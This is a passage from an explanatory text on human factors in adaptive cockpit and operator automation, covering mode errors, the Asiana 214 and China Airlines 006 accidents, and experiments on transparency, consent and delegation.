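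Twenty airline pilots flew the simulation. They could operate the system in routine conditions, but unusual events under time pressure exposed gaps in their understanding. In one test, the pilots had to abandon a take-off early, while the autothrottle was still set to provide take-off power. They needed to disconnect the autothrottle, or it would push the thrust levers forward again after they pulled them back, but many of them did not.

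These results show that qualified pilots can have serious gaps in their knowledge of a system they use every day. Sarter and Woods chose the events to reveal those gaps, so the results don't measure how often the gaps cause trouble. An ordinary flight might contain none of these events, which helps explain how a pilot could fly for years without discovering what they had misunderstood.

Sarter and Woods also argued that automation had changed the nature of mode errors. On a simple device, only the user changes the mode, so a user who remembers their last selection knows the current mode. On a modern flight deck, the mode can also change because the aircraft reaches a certain height, because the software prevents it from flying too slowly, or because the other pilot has pressed a button. Pilots can therefore be in the wrong mode without having done anything. The aircraft may then do something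 they did not expect and can't immediately explain, which is called an automation surprise.

Sarter's later review of about twenty years of research, *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, listed poor feedback and pilots' inadequate understanding of the automation among the main causes of mode errors. Adaptive automation is likely to make both problems worse. Pilots can learn when to expect a mode change that always happens at a certain height, but one that depends on their estimated workload may happen at different times on two almost identical flights.

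### A misunderstood mode: Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people were seriously injured. A captain new to the 777 was flying under an instructor's supervision while a third pilot observed. The automation changed modes during the approach, and none of the three pilots noticed a crucial change. The automation did not respond to the pilots' mental state, so this was not a failure of that kind of adaptive automation.

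The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Two of its investigators later explained the pilots' reasoning at a conference, as Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reported. The main events were as follows:

1. The aircraft was too high, so the trainee captain selected a mode called "flight level change", expecting it to reduce thrust and make the aircraft descend faster.
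2. This mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the pilots have selected. Less than a minute earlier, the trainee had selected 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that height, so the autopilot began to climb.
3. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This made the autothrottle switch to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
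4. The cockpit display signalled the new mode for ten seconds, but none of the pilots noticed.
5. The aircraft slowed to the correct approach speed of 137 knots at a height of 500 feet, then kept slowing because the engines were still at idle.
6. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the trainee took at least 24. They tried to abandon the landing when the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late.

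All three failures of understanding occurred within a few minutes. The trainee did not know why the aircraft was climbing, having apparently forgotten about the 3,000 feet. Nobody noticed the switch to HOLD. The trainee also predicted the next change wrongly, expecting the autothrottle to resume control of the speed. The trainee believed that even if it didn't, it would automatically prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly. The autothrottle did have such a feature, but it did not work in HOLD.

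Another rule depended on the order in which the pilots used two switches. Each pilot has a flight director, a display that shows how to steer, with its own on-off switch. The airline's pilots had an informal practice of turning both off for a visual approach and then turning the supervising pilot's back on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed mode again and held the speed at 137 knots, but on this flight they were never both off at once. The same final switch positions could therefore leave the speed under automatic control or not, depending on whether both had been off together. A pilot could not tell which by looking at the switches, just as nobody in the earlier example could tell who had a task from a workload reading and two thresholds.

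Opacity was only part of the cause. The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's poor management of the descent, the unintended loss of speed control, the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and the airline's training had not described well enough. The others were fatigue, poor communication, inadequate supervision and the trainee's lack of training in visual approaches.

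The instructor was setting the flaps when the trainee selected the new mode, and the trainee did not announce the selection, although the airline's procedures required it. Each pilot later thought that the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. The trainee was already pulling on the control column with a force of 15 to 20 pounds, because they had not adjusted the aircraft's trim to relieve it. Rosenkrans reports that this made the extra pull needed at low speed less noticeable.

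A ground instructor at the airline had told the trainee's class when the autothrottle would not protect the aircraft's speed. Better training might still have helped, but learning about an exception in a classroom is different from recognising that it applies during a hurried approach. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked for improved training on the autothrottle's modes and a review of the 777's speed control to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive.

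### Compensation that hides a fault

Automation can become hard to follow even if its mode never changes. In Bainbridge's example of the leaking tank, described earlier, a controller kept the level normal by compensating more and more for the leak. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the trouble in such cases was poor feedback rather than too much automation. The machines of the time could take over control, but they could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as human colleagues naturally do.

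One of Norman's examples was China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed off the California coast on 19 February 1985. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructed the flight from its data recorder. The aircraft was at 41,000 feet, almost ten hours out of Taipei, when the outermost engine on the right failed to respond to the throttle and then stopped producing power. The other three engines pushed the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel left.

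The autopilot could turn the wheel at most 22.9 degrees and had no control of the rudder, which is the most effective way to counter uneven thrust. As the aircraft slowed down, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to keep the wings roughly level.

| Time | Wheel turned to the left | Further turn available to the autopilot | Angle of the wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 15.9° | 2° to the left |
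| 10:13:10 | 20° | 2.9° | 3° to the left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | none | 3° to the left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | none | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | almost none | 23° to the right |

For more than a minute, the angle of the wings hardly changed while the autopilot used up its remaining ability to correct the angle. A pilot checking only whether the aircraft was level would have seen nothing wrong. Once the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll to the right and within another 50 seconds had tilted by 23 degrees.

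The captain was watching the airspeed fall and disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft had tilted 64 degrees. It rolled over and dived into cloud, where the pilots became disoriented and thought their instruments had failed. They regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft had lost parts of its tail. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

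Norman imagined that the captain had handed the flying to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, both arrangements are automatic. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further to the left would probably have mentioned it, whereas the autopilot made the same correction silently. A tired first officer might have said nothing, but the thought experiment shows that the captain needed to know how much the autopilot was correcting to keep the wings level and how much more it could correct.

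The information was not completely hidden, because the wheel had turned. However, pilots don't normally check the wheel's position when they scan their instruments, and the captain's hands were not on it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Once the aircraft started to roll, though, the instrument that shows the angle of the wings displayed the roll clearly, right beside the airspeed indicator, so for the last 50 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, the problem was attention rather than masking.

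The investigators therefore gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and failure to monitor the instruments. They listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The captain had been trained to use the rudder and disconnect the autopilot soon after an engine problem, but did neither for more than three minutes. It was past two in the morning in Taipei, but the investigators found that the evidence did not support fatigue as a cause. Crews on two earlier flights of the same aircraft had dealt with similar trouble in the same engine and continued safely.

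The automation in this accident also did not respond to the pilots' mental state. The autopilot worked as designed, in the same mode, until shortly before the captain disconnected it. But the same kind of masking could occur in an adaptive system that takes over more tasks as an operator tires. Overall performance would stay steady, so the operator and any supervisor might not realise how much the automation was contributing until it reached its limit.

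### When both sides adapt

In the cases so far, the automation followed fixed rules, even if the operator did not know them. A system that learns from the operator can change its rules, and the operator's response to the system then affects what it learns.

Suppose a system starts sorting a dispatcher's incoming messages when ten are waiting. The dispatcher gets used to this and stops hurrying when eight are waiting, because the system will soon help. The system records that a queue of eight nearly always grows to ten, and begins to help at eight. The dispatcher adjusts again and stops hurrying at six. After a few more rounds, the system is sorting almost all the messages, although neither the dispatcher nor the designers decided that it should.

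The software can't determine from this record whether the dispatcher needed help or was waiting for it. Its prediction that the queue will grow is accurate partly because of its own earlier behaviour. Similarly, what the dispatcher learned in the first week about when help arrives is wrong by the third week, and a description of the original rule would now mislead them.

Operators change their behaviour in response to automation. Lee and Seppelt give the example of anti-lock brakes, which prevent a car's wheels from locking and help drivers stay in control in an emergency. The brakes have improved safety less than engineers expected, partly because drivers adapted to them. Trust also changes slowly, so people may continue to distrust automation that has performed badly even when it performs well. If a system learns from how often people reject its help, some of those rejections will be reactions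 to an earlier version of the system.

The dispatcher example shows how such a loop could work, but there is little evidence about how often such loops occur. Johnson found that most experiments on adaptive automation did not examine systems that learn about a person over time. A system could also have the opposite effect, offering less help as the operator improves and so giving them more practice.

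### Whether operators need an explanation

One could object that operators don't need to understand how automation works as long as it works. Few drivers could explain how their anti-lock brakes regulate the pressure. Asiana made a similar argument after the 2013 crash, saying that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed even in HOLD, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. With such an autothrottle, the trainee's misunderstanding might not have mattered.

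This is a good argument for simpler and more reliable designs. The NTSB also recommended making the automation less complex, and pointed to the need for a timely alarm when an aircraft is too low and slow on approach. In the last seconds of the Asiana approach, such a signal to add power would have been more useful to the crew than a display explaining the autothrottle's modes.

But operators who see only outcomes may respond to an unwanted one in a way that causes another problem. The Asiana trainee noticed an unwanted climb and stopped it by pulling back the thrust levers, which also turned off the speed control. Someone who knew that the aircraft was climbing towards 3,000 feet could have chosen a different mode or a lower altitude.

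Reliable outcomes are also not enough if the operator has to take over when the automation reaches its limits. The autopilot on the China Airlines flight kept the wings level until it no longer could. *The Human Side of Automation* similarly argues that full automation in cars is good but partial automation is dangerous, because its successes can leave drivers less able to respond when it fails.

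Operators need to know more than the outcome but less than the full mechanism. Miller's argument that people who had to know everything would save no mental work also applies here. The China Airlines captain needed to know that the autopilot had almost no correction left, but not how it calculated its corrections. The Asiana crew needed to know that nothing was controlling their speed. Both cockpits showed a sign of the problem, a turned wheel in the first and a message on a display in the second, but the pilots missed it.

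## What happens when the adaptation is shown to the operator

Those two accidents show that operators do not always use the information on a display. The argument for showing them the adaptation is that those who do take in the information can notice a change, judge whether it makes sense, prepare for the next one, and rely on the system as much as they should.

Suppose an adaptive system answers an air traffic controller's routine messages whenever it estimates that the controller is overloaded. A controller who sees it start will not waste time on messages that the system is already answering. If the screen also shows the workload estimate, the controller can judge whether the help is needed, and can finish another task before the estimate falls far enough for the system to hand the messages back. After a few weeks, the controller may also learn that the estimates are sensible in ordinary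 traffic but poor in storms, and watch the system more closely during storms.

In a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compared this remedy with automating less. Automating less reduces the effect of a failure but gives up some of the benefit in normal work. A display that kept operators aware of what the automation was doing might reduce the effect of a failure and keep the whole benefit, which Wickens called a possible "free lunch". Miller's argument about delegation suggests that operators would still lose some of the benefit, because following what a subordinate does takes some of the effort that delegating saved. A display is worth having only if the effort it saves or the harm it prevents outweighs the effort of reading it.

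### What a display can show

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that engineers use the word "transparent" in two nearly opposite ways. People who build remote-controlled robots may call a system transparent when the operator hardly notices it. In research on opacity, the word means that the operator can see into the automation.

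In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the most common scheme for deciding what to show the operator. It has three levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the display shows | Example for the air traffic controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the automation is doing and what it is for | It is answering routine messages to reduce workload |
| 2 | The reasons | Estimated workload is 74, and the limit is 70 |
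| 3 | The expected result, and how uncertain it is | The messages will probably come back in two to six minutes |

The levels match the three parts of situation awareness, and roughly match the three ways adaptation can be opaque. However, a display that shows the current state does not necessarily show that it has changed. A label that reads "automatic" gives level 1 information, but a controller who last looked when it read "manual" has to remember that to notice the difference. A display can draw attention to the change by flashing or changing colour for a few seconds, as the Asiana cockpit did, but an operator who is looking elsewhere can miss that too.

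Gary Klein and colleagues in 2004, and Matthew Johnson and colleagues in 2014, asked what people need from any partner in a shared task. They wanted machine partners to be observable, predictable and directable. Others can see the relevant parts of an observable partner's status and intentions, plan around what a predictable partner will do, and change what a directable partner does. A display can make a machine observable and help make it predictable, although a machine that always does the same thing at the same time is predictable without one. A directable machine needs controls. If the controller can see that the messages are about to come back but cannot delay them, the system is observable and predictable but not directable.

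Van de Merwe and colleagues found eight experiments that used Chen's levels and none that tested the scheme of Johnson and colleagues. The research therefore provides much more evidence about the effects of giving operators information than about letting them act on it.

### Proposals, supervision and monitoring

To find out whether transparency helps, van de Merwe and colleagues searched for research published between 2000 and January 2021. They found 1,714 articles and kept 17, all experiments comparing more and less transparent versions of an automated system in safety-critical work. The results depended on the operator's job.

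| Operator's job | Experiments | Effects of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting the automation's proposals | 6 | More accurate decisions in most of those that measured this, no change in workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervising the automation and stepping in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better awareness, lower workload and better performance |
| Only monitoring | 6 | No clear pattern |

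Workload rose in only two of the 17 experiments. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the displays. In the other, people supervising a robot rated the work as more physically demanding, perhaps because they had more text to read. This is encouraging for the idea that showing operators more can help them without adding to their workload, but twelve of the experiments used students or other people without expertise in the work, and some had as few as ten participants. The studies also reported their statistics too inconsistently for the reviewers to combine them, so the review shows the general direction of the effects but not their size. Most of the experiments concerned advice, vehicles or robots, not automation that takes over a person's task and later gives it back.

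Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators are among the most realistic in the review. In the first, the displays showed the automation's activity next to the pumps and valves it controlled. Operators found the work less complex and responded faster to problems, but their ratings of their own awareness did not change. In the second, the automation also gave spoken feedback. Operators reported better awareness when the feedback included both what equipment had failed and why than when it included only what had failed or when there was no feedback.

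The third experiment gave a different result. A single automated system started up the whole plant from cold while the operators watched, and extra screens showed its current step, what it had done and what it would do next. These screens didn't improve awareness, workload or success in reaching the plant's goals, and operators detected fewer abnormal readings with them than without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators had trouble watching the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. In the earlier experiments, an operator looking at a valve could see the automation's activity in the same glance. The automation in the third experiment was also far more extensive, so where the information appeared may not explain the whole difference.

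None of this shows whether transparency helps when the automation first fails, which is when the lumberjack effect should be strongest. Wickens described research by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore that tested this. Forty-eight people with experience of air traffic control guided simulated traffic using software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several periods of sound recommendations, the software recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to a third one. Half the participants had only the usual radar picture, seen from above, while the other half also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights. The side view improved performance a little in normal operation and a lot at the first failure, and the participants who had it knew more about the traffic.

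Wickens hoped for this pattern, but the side view showed the aircraft, not the software's reasoning. Wickens counts a clear picture of the data the automation uses as a form of transparency. Such a picture would probably also help a controller working without automation, so the experiment is better evidence for good displays of the situation than for explanations of what a machine is doing.

### Better use of advice, without more errors caught

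A group at the University of Western Australia has studied explanations more closely. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of detection, how much each of these mattered for the mission, and conditions such as rain. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

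For half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the software gave to each criterion. For the other half, it also showed the software's score for each vehicle and the conditions used to calculate it. A student could then catch a mistake by noticing, for example, that the map showed rain on a vehicle's path but the calculation left it out.

| Measure | Less information | More information |
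|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

In 100 missions, 75 of the recommendations would be right and 25 wrong. Students would make about four more good choices with the fuller display than with the sparser one, nearly all of them by accepting good advice. With either display, they would follow about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations. When the students practised without the software, they chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time, roughly the same as with the software and the sparser display. They did clearly better only with the fuller display, although they had also had more practice by then.

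Psychologists separate the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to accept it. Let H be the proportion of correct recommendations that someone accepts, and F the proportion of wrong ones. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good advice from bad, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting advice. With the sparser display, H was 0.86 and F was 0.28, which gives a d′ of 1.66 and a c of −0.25. With the fuller one, H was 0.91 and F was 0.27, which gives 1.95 and −0.36. (The study calculated d′ and c for each student before averaging, so its figures differ slightly.) With the extra information, the students were better at telling good advice from bad but also leaned further towards accepting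 advice. Both changes came almost entirely from their accepting more of the good advice, since F hardly changed.

Tatasciore and colleagues also told some of the students how confident the software was in each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that it was right 90 per cent of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent, but the ratings didn't explain what might be wrong with a recommendation. Students accepted less of the advice when the software was less confident. They rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no better than that of students who didn't see the ratings.

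How often the software is right also affects what a fuller display can do. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people used software that was right on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. The fuller display removed people's tendency to reject good advice from the less reliable software, but not their tendency to accept bad advice from the more reliable software. The second result is more worrying for operators whose automation rarely fails, because they may see no reason to study the explanation.

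In a later experiment, reported in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the information separately from the advice. Extra information made people faster whether or not the software recommended a vehicle, but it improved their decisions only when the software made a recommendation. The information may therefore have helped partly by making it easier to go along with the software. An adaptive system that asks permission to take over a task is also giving advice, so a detailed reason might make an operator more willing to accept a sensible handoff without making them better at refusing a bad one.

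### An experiment with Army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested both transparency and consent with automation that took tasks over and gave them back. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 qualified Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop computer:

- press the matching button when one of four lights came on
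- retune a radio when a spoken message used their call sign
- use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target
- run pumps to keep two fuel tanks near a set level.

The automation could do any of these about as well as a beginner or slightly better. An estimate of the aviator's workload triggered each handoff. The estimate came from a computer model with a workload score for each of 192 combinations of task demands. Sensors also recorded the aviators' heart and eye activity, but only for later analysis. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system picked the task whose removal would help most. When it fell below a lower limit, the system picked a task to give back.

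Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions, which combined two kinds of display with two kinds of handoff. Unlike the opaque display, the transparent display had a panel that graphed the estimated workload and the two limits. With voluntary handoffs, the system suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to accept it. With forced handoffs, the system made the change, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it.

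The opaque display was only relatively opaque, because a row of switches, one for each task, stayed on the screen in all four conditions. When handoffs were voluntary, a switch turned red to suggest giving the task to the automation and green to suggest taking it back. An aviator with the opaque display therefore knew that a change was due and which task it concerned. Aviators had learned what the colours meant, so they also knew roughly why the change was due, since red meant that estimated workload was too high. The panel also showed the size of the estimate and how close it was to a limit. The experiment therefore compared more and less detail about reasons and coming changes, rather than visible and hidden changes.

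In the study, the transparent display raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35) and worsened comprehension and projection, the ability to anticipate what will happen next (p = .005, η² = .29). Here η² is roughly the share of the variation in a combined score that the display accounts for, after setting aside differences between people. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays (p = .098). Voluntary handoffs improved awareness (p < .001, η² = .58) and trust (p = .002, η² = .34) but had no significant effect on overall workload. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommended opaque displays with voluntary handoffs for normal operations, and more transparency in training or on request.

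The study's averages do not support all of this. The table leaves out the minus signs the team added to some scores so that higher numbers would always mean higher workload or trust.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to lights | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
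| Score for radio messages | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Perception questions | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension questions | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection questions | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Share of gaze on the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

When the team tested the workload measures one at a time, only multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to lights differed significantly between the displays, and both were better with the transparent panel. The pilots' ratings of their workload were almost the same with either display. Average comprehension was lower with the panel, at 0.70 compared with 0.78, but average projection was more than twice as high, at 0.63 compared with 0.29.

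The contradiction may come from how the team merged ten workload measures into seven components. This procedure doesn't fix the direction of a component, since reversing all its signs describes the data equally well. A significant result therefore shows that the two displays had different effects, but only the original measures can show which was better.

The team also calculated the formula that best distinguished sessions with the panel from sessions without it. Multitasking had a large positive weight in this formula, and sessions without the panel scored higher, which the team interpreted as better multitasking. But the team had reversed the multitasking scores before combining them, so a higher number should mean worse multitasking. A similar formula for awareness gave projection a negative weight, so the higher scores without the panel again fit the lower projection in the table. The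 table could be wrong instead of the interpretation, and only the underlying data could settle which. Until someone checks, the η² of .35 is evidence that the panel affected the aviators' work, but not that it made the work harder.

The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger, because the averages support most of the conclusion. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, and radio scores averaged 69 and 44. One comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who had operated the switches themselves would remember this better. The result is therefore good evidence that asking for consent makes operators notice a change, but weaker evidence that they understood the rest of the situation better. Operators with voluntary handoffs did slightly worse on the perception questions, which asked about things like the current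 state of the lights.

The evidence on trust is weaker than the overall result suggests. The aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between voluntary and forced handoffs. The only individual measure that did was how much they looked at the fuel task while it was automated, which averaged 13 per cent with voluntary handoffs and 26 per cent with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpreted less looking as better-judged trust, but it could also be the inattention that makes operators miss failures, especially since this automation performed at only about 80 per cent. Aviators may also have looked more after forced handoffs because they had just lost a task without being asked and wanted to find out what was happening.

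Both comparisons also changed more than one thing. The transparent panel gave aviators some control over how the automation chose its actions, so it made the system more directable as well as more observable. Under forced handoffs, operators could neither refuse a change nor reverse it, and the experiment can't show which loss mattered more.

The setting also limits the results. The four tasks already filled much of the screen, and the aviators had to look away from them to read the panel's moving graph. They had only a short practice run in each condition before the ten-minute sessions. A pilot who had used such a panel for a year might read it at a glance, or might have stopped looking at it. The tasks resembled flying only loosely, and mistakes had no consequences. The graph's estimate also followed directly from the tasks on the screen. An estimate from brain waves or heart rate would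 be noisier and harder to interpret, so displaying it could confuse operators more, but they would also have more reason to check it.

### Choosing what to show, and when

A display can show that a change has happened, why it happened or what will come next, but experiments rarely test these kinds of information separately. All 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review compared displays with more and less information, and many added reasons and forecasts to a display that already showed the current action. A few results still help to distinguish the effects of each kind.

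Showing that a change has happened takes the least space. In the Army experiment, a coloured switch was enough to alert the aviators to a suggested handoff, and having to respond to it probably helped them remember which tasks they had handed off. Explanations take longer to absorb, but even a short one may help. In the second nuclear experiment, operators reported better awareness when they heard why equipment had failed.

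The evidence on forecasts is mixed. The Army aviators anticipated events much better with the panel, if the table is right. But in one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, a robot reported what it saw and how it was turning, and in one condition also said that it was turning to avoid a collision. The extra information didn't improve people's awareness, perhaps because they could already guess why it would turn away from an obstacle. A forecast is more useful when the operator can't work it out from the situation, as with a hidden workload estimate.

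Designers could limit the extra reading by providing details only on request. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments with 161 students, using much the same vehicle task as before. They expected students who asked for the fuller display to study it more carefully. Students chose it on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it appeared at once and carried no penalty. About a fifth of the students never chose it. In the first experiment, where students rated each mission's difficulty, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as harder.

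Letting students choose when to see the fuller display did not make them more accurate than showing them either display all the time. In the first experiment, it also raised their workload ratings, perhaps because deciding whether to ask was another task. The constant fuller display did not clearly improve overall accuracy in these experiments either, so the on-demand version had little benefit to preserve. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their group's experiments, they found that the constant fuller display helped people tell good advice from bad, decide faster and feel less burdened, but did not help them reject more of the wrong recommendations.

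Practice also seems to matter. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the fuller display made no difference for students who used it first, but students who had already completed two other sets of missions made faster and more accurate decisions with it. An experiment that gives people a new display for ten minutes may therefore underestimate how much it would help them later.

Vogl and colleagues recommended giving details on request but did not test this. Relying on requests is a particular weakness in adaptive automation because operators can ask why something changed only if they know that it changed. A pilot who has not noticed that the automation has stopped controlling the speed will not open a panel that explains it. It therefore makes sense to announce every important change without being asked, and to keep the longer explanation available for when the operator has time. The announcement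 also has to come at a suitable moment. O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive systems work better when they follow rules of etiquette like those of a human crew.

The system itself could vary how much it shows, instead of leaving that choice to the operator. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system, built for a simulated search of buildings that might contain gunmen. A robot inspected each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. If p is the probability of gunmen, light armour takes 3 + 20p seconds on average, so heavy armour is quicker when p is above 20 per cent. A person who knows p can therefore check the recommendation without knowing how the robot's sensors work.

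The robot's simplest display showed only its finding and recommendation, and a fuller one added a bar showing how dangerous the building seemed. The system estimated the operator's trust and workload from whether they followed the recommendations and how long they took, then chose how much to show them. Akash and colleagues concluded that adjusting the display this way could improve the joint performance of operator and robot. However, the display then also changes for reasons the operator can't see. If the danger bar disappears, the operator may wonder whether the system judged them too busy to read it or the robot's sensor has failed.

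## Who should start the change

The main argument for adaptable automation, which leaves every change to the operator, is that operators who order a change know that it happened and why. They can also expect no other change until they order one. For example, operators would not have to wonder why the danger bar had disappeared if they had removed it themselves. Even having to approve a change seemed to help the Army aviators notice it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, add that people who value their skill at manual control may not accept a computer that decides when they can use it.

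However, people can order a change without understanding what they have ordered. Inagaki describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. Its pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was in a different mode and took the aircraft down at 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, the aircraft would have lost only about 880 feet per minute at the intended angle. The pilots could have noticed the difference from their instruments, but people may see little reason to check a change they started themselves.

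### Delegating to automation

An on-off switch gives the operator only two choices. Miller and Parasuraman proposed that operators instead delegate to automation as a supervisor delegates to staff. In Playbook, their prototype for planning unmanned aircraft flights, the operator calls a "play", as in a sports team's playbook, and the software works out the details.

Miller describes each act of delegation on three dimensions:

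- Abstraction is how broad the task is. "Photograph that target" is more abstract than "fly to this point on the map".
- Authority is how far the automation can go without checking with the supervisor.
- Aggregation is which resources the automation can use, such as one aircraft or a whole squadron.

Authority has six grades, apart from giving none at all.

| Grade | What the automation may do | What the supervisor can still do |
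|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting | Nothing, once the task is delegated |
| Inform | Decide and act, but it must report | Read the report |
| Override | Decide, act and report | Step in and change any part of the plan |
| Approval | Make a plan, then carry it out if the supervisor agrees | Accept or reject the plan before anything happens |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan | Choose the plan and who carries it out |
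| Monitor | Comment on the supervisor's own plan | Plan and act, with or without using the comments |

A supervisor can give different grades for different parts of a task. Miller's example is a play called "overfly target", which sends an unmanned aircraft close enough to a target to photograph it.

| Part of the task | Grade | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Get an aircraft airborne | Approval | The automation proposes an aircraft and waits for the operator to agree |
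| Fly to the target | Full | It chooses a route and flies it without reporting |
| Photograph the target | Recommend | It suggests how to take the picture, and the operator decides |
| "Destage", the last step | Inform | It completes the step and reports what it did |

The automation can also have different levels of authority over different resources. It might have full authority to use an aircraft belonging to the operator's company, but need approval to use one belonging to the whole battalion. If only the battalion's aircraft could reach the target, the automation would have to stop and request approval, even though it was free to choose the route.

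Some combinations are impossible or forbidden. If a person cannot inspect the small adjustments that keep an aircraft steady, the automation needs full or inform authority over them. Military rules may require a person to approve every weapon release, in which case the automation can have at most approval authority.

With this arrangement, operators know which steps the automation can take without asking, because they set the limits themselves. But, as Miller's argument about workload and unpredictability implies, they still don't know which route it will fly. They also have to remember four grades instead of one, which may be difficult. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises experiments in which people supervised several simulated aircraft, first assigning targets to them and then changing their routes. People finished both tasks faster when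 the tasks had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that people with mixed levels lost track of what the automation was set to do. But the experimenters chose the levels, and people might remember a mixture better if they had chosen it themselves.

### The effort of asking for help

Operators need help most when they have the least attention left to request it. Inagaki quotes Rouse's observation that someone with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Operators may also misjudge when they need help. In a 1993 experiment that Inagaki cites, Harris, Hancock and Arthur found that tired people were less likely to turn on automation, even when they were supposed to use it. A year later, Harris and colleagues found that when workload changed suddenly or unexpectedly, letting people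 decide could be less beneficial than letting a computer decide.

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) measured the burden of making this decision. For three 15-minute periods, students simultaneously kept a moving circle on a target, managed fuel tanks and watched for failures in an automated system. The automation could take over only the circle task.

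In the first experiment, half of the students had a system that switched this task between manual and automatic according to their EEG engagement index. Each of the others received the same schedule of switches as a student in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity. In the second experiment, half of the students could press a key to automate the task for ten seconds. Each of the others received a partner's schedule and had no control over it. The team analysed data from 36 of the 40 students in each experiment.

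| Who or what controlled the switching | Error on the circle task | Error on the fuel task | Failures detected | Workload rating, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's EEG | 29.8 | 160 | 87% | 58.6 |
| A partner's EEG | 28.1 | 146 | 77% | 63.3 |
| The student's key presses | 33.6 | 183 | 89% | 73.5 |
| A partner's key presses | 27.2 | 128 | 82% | 60.5 |

Students who controlled the automation rated their workload 13 points higher than partners who received the same help (p = .016), and they managed the fuel tanks worse (p = .002). The automation switched at the same times for both groups, so the likely cause was the extra job of deciding when to switch.

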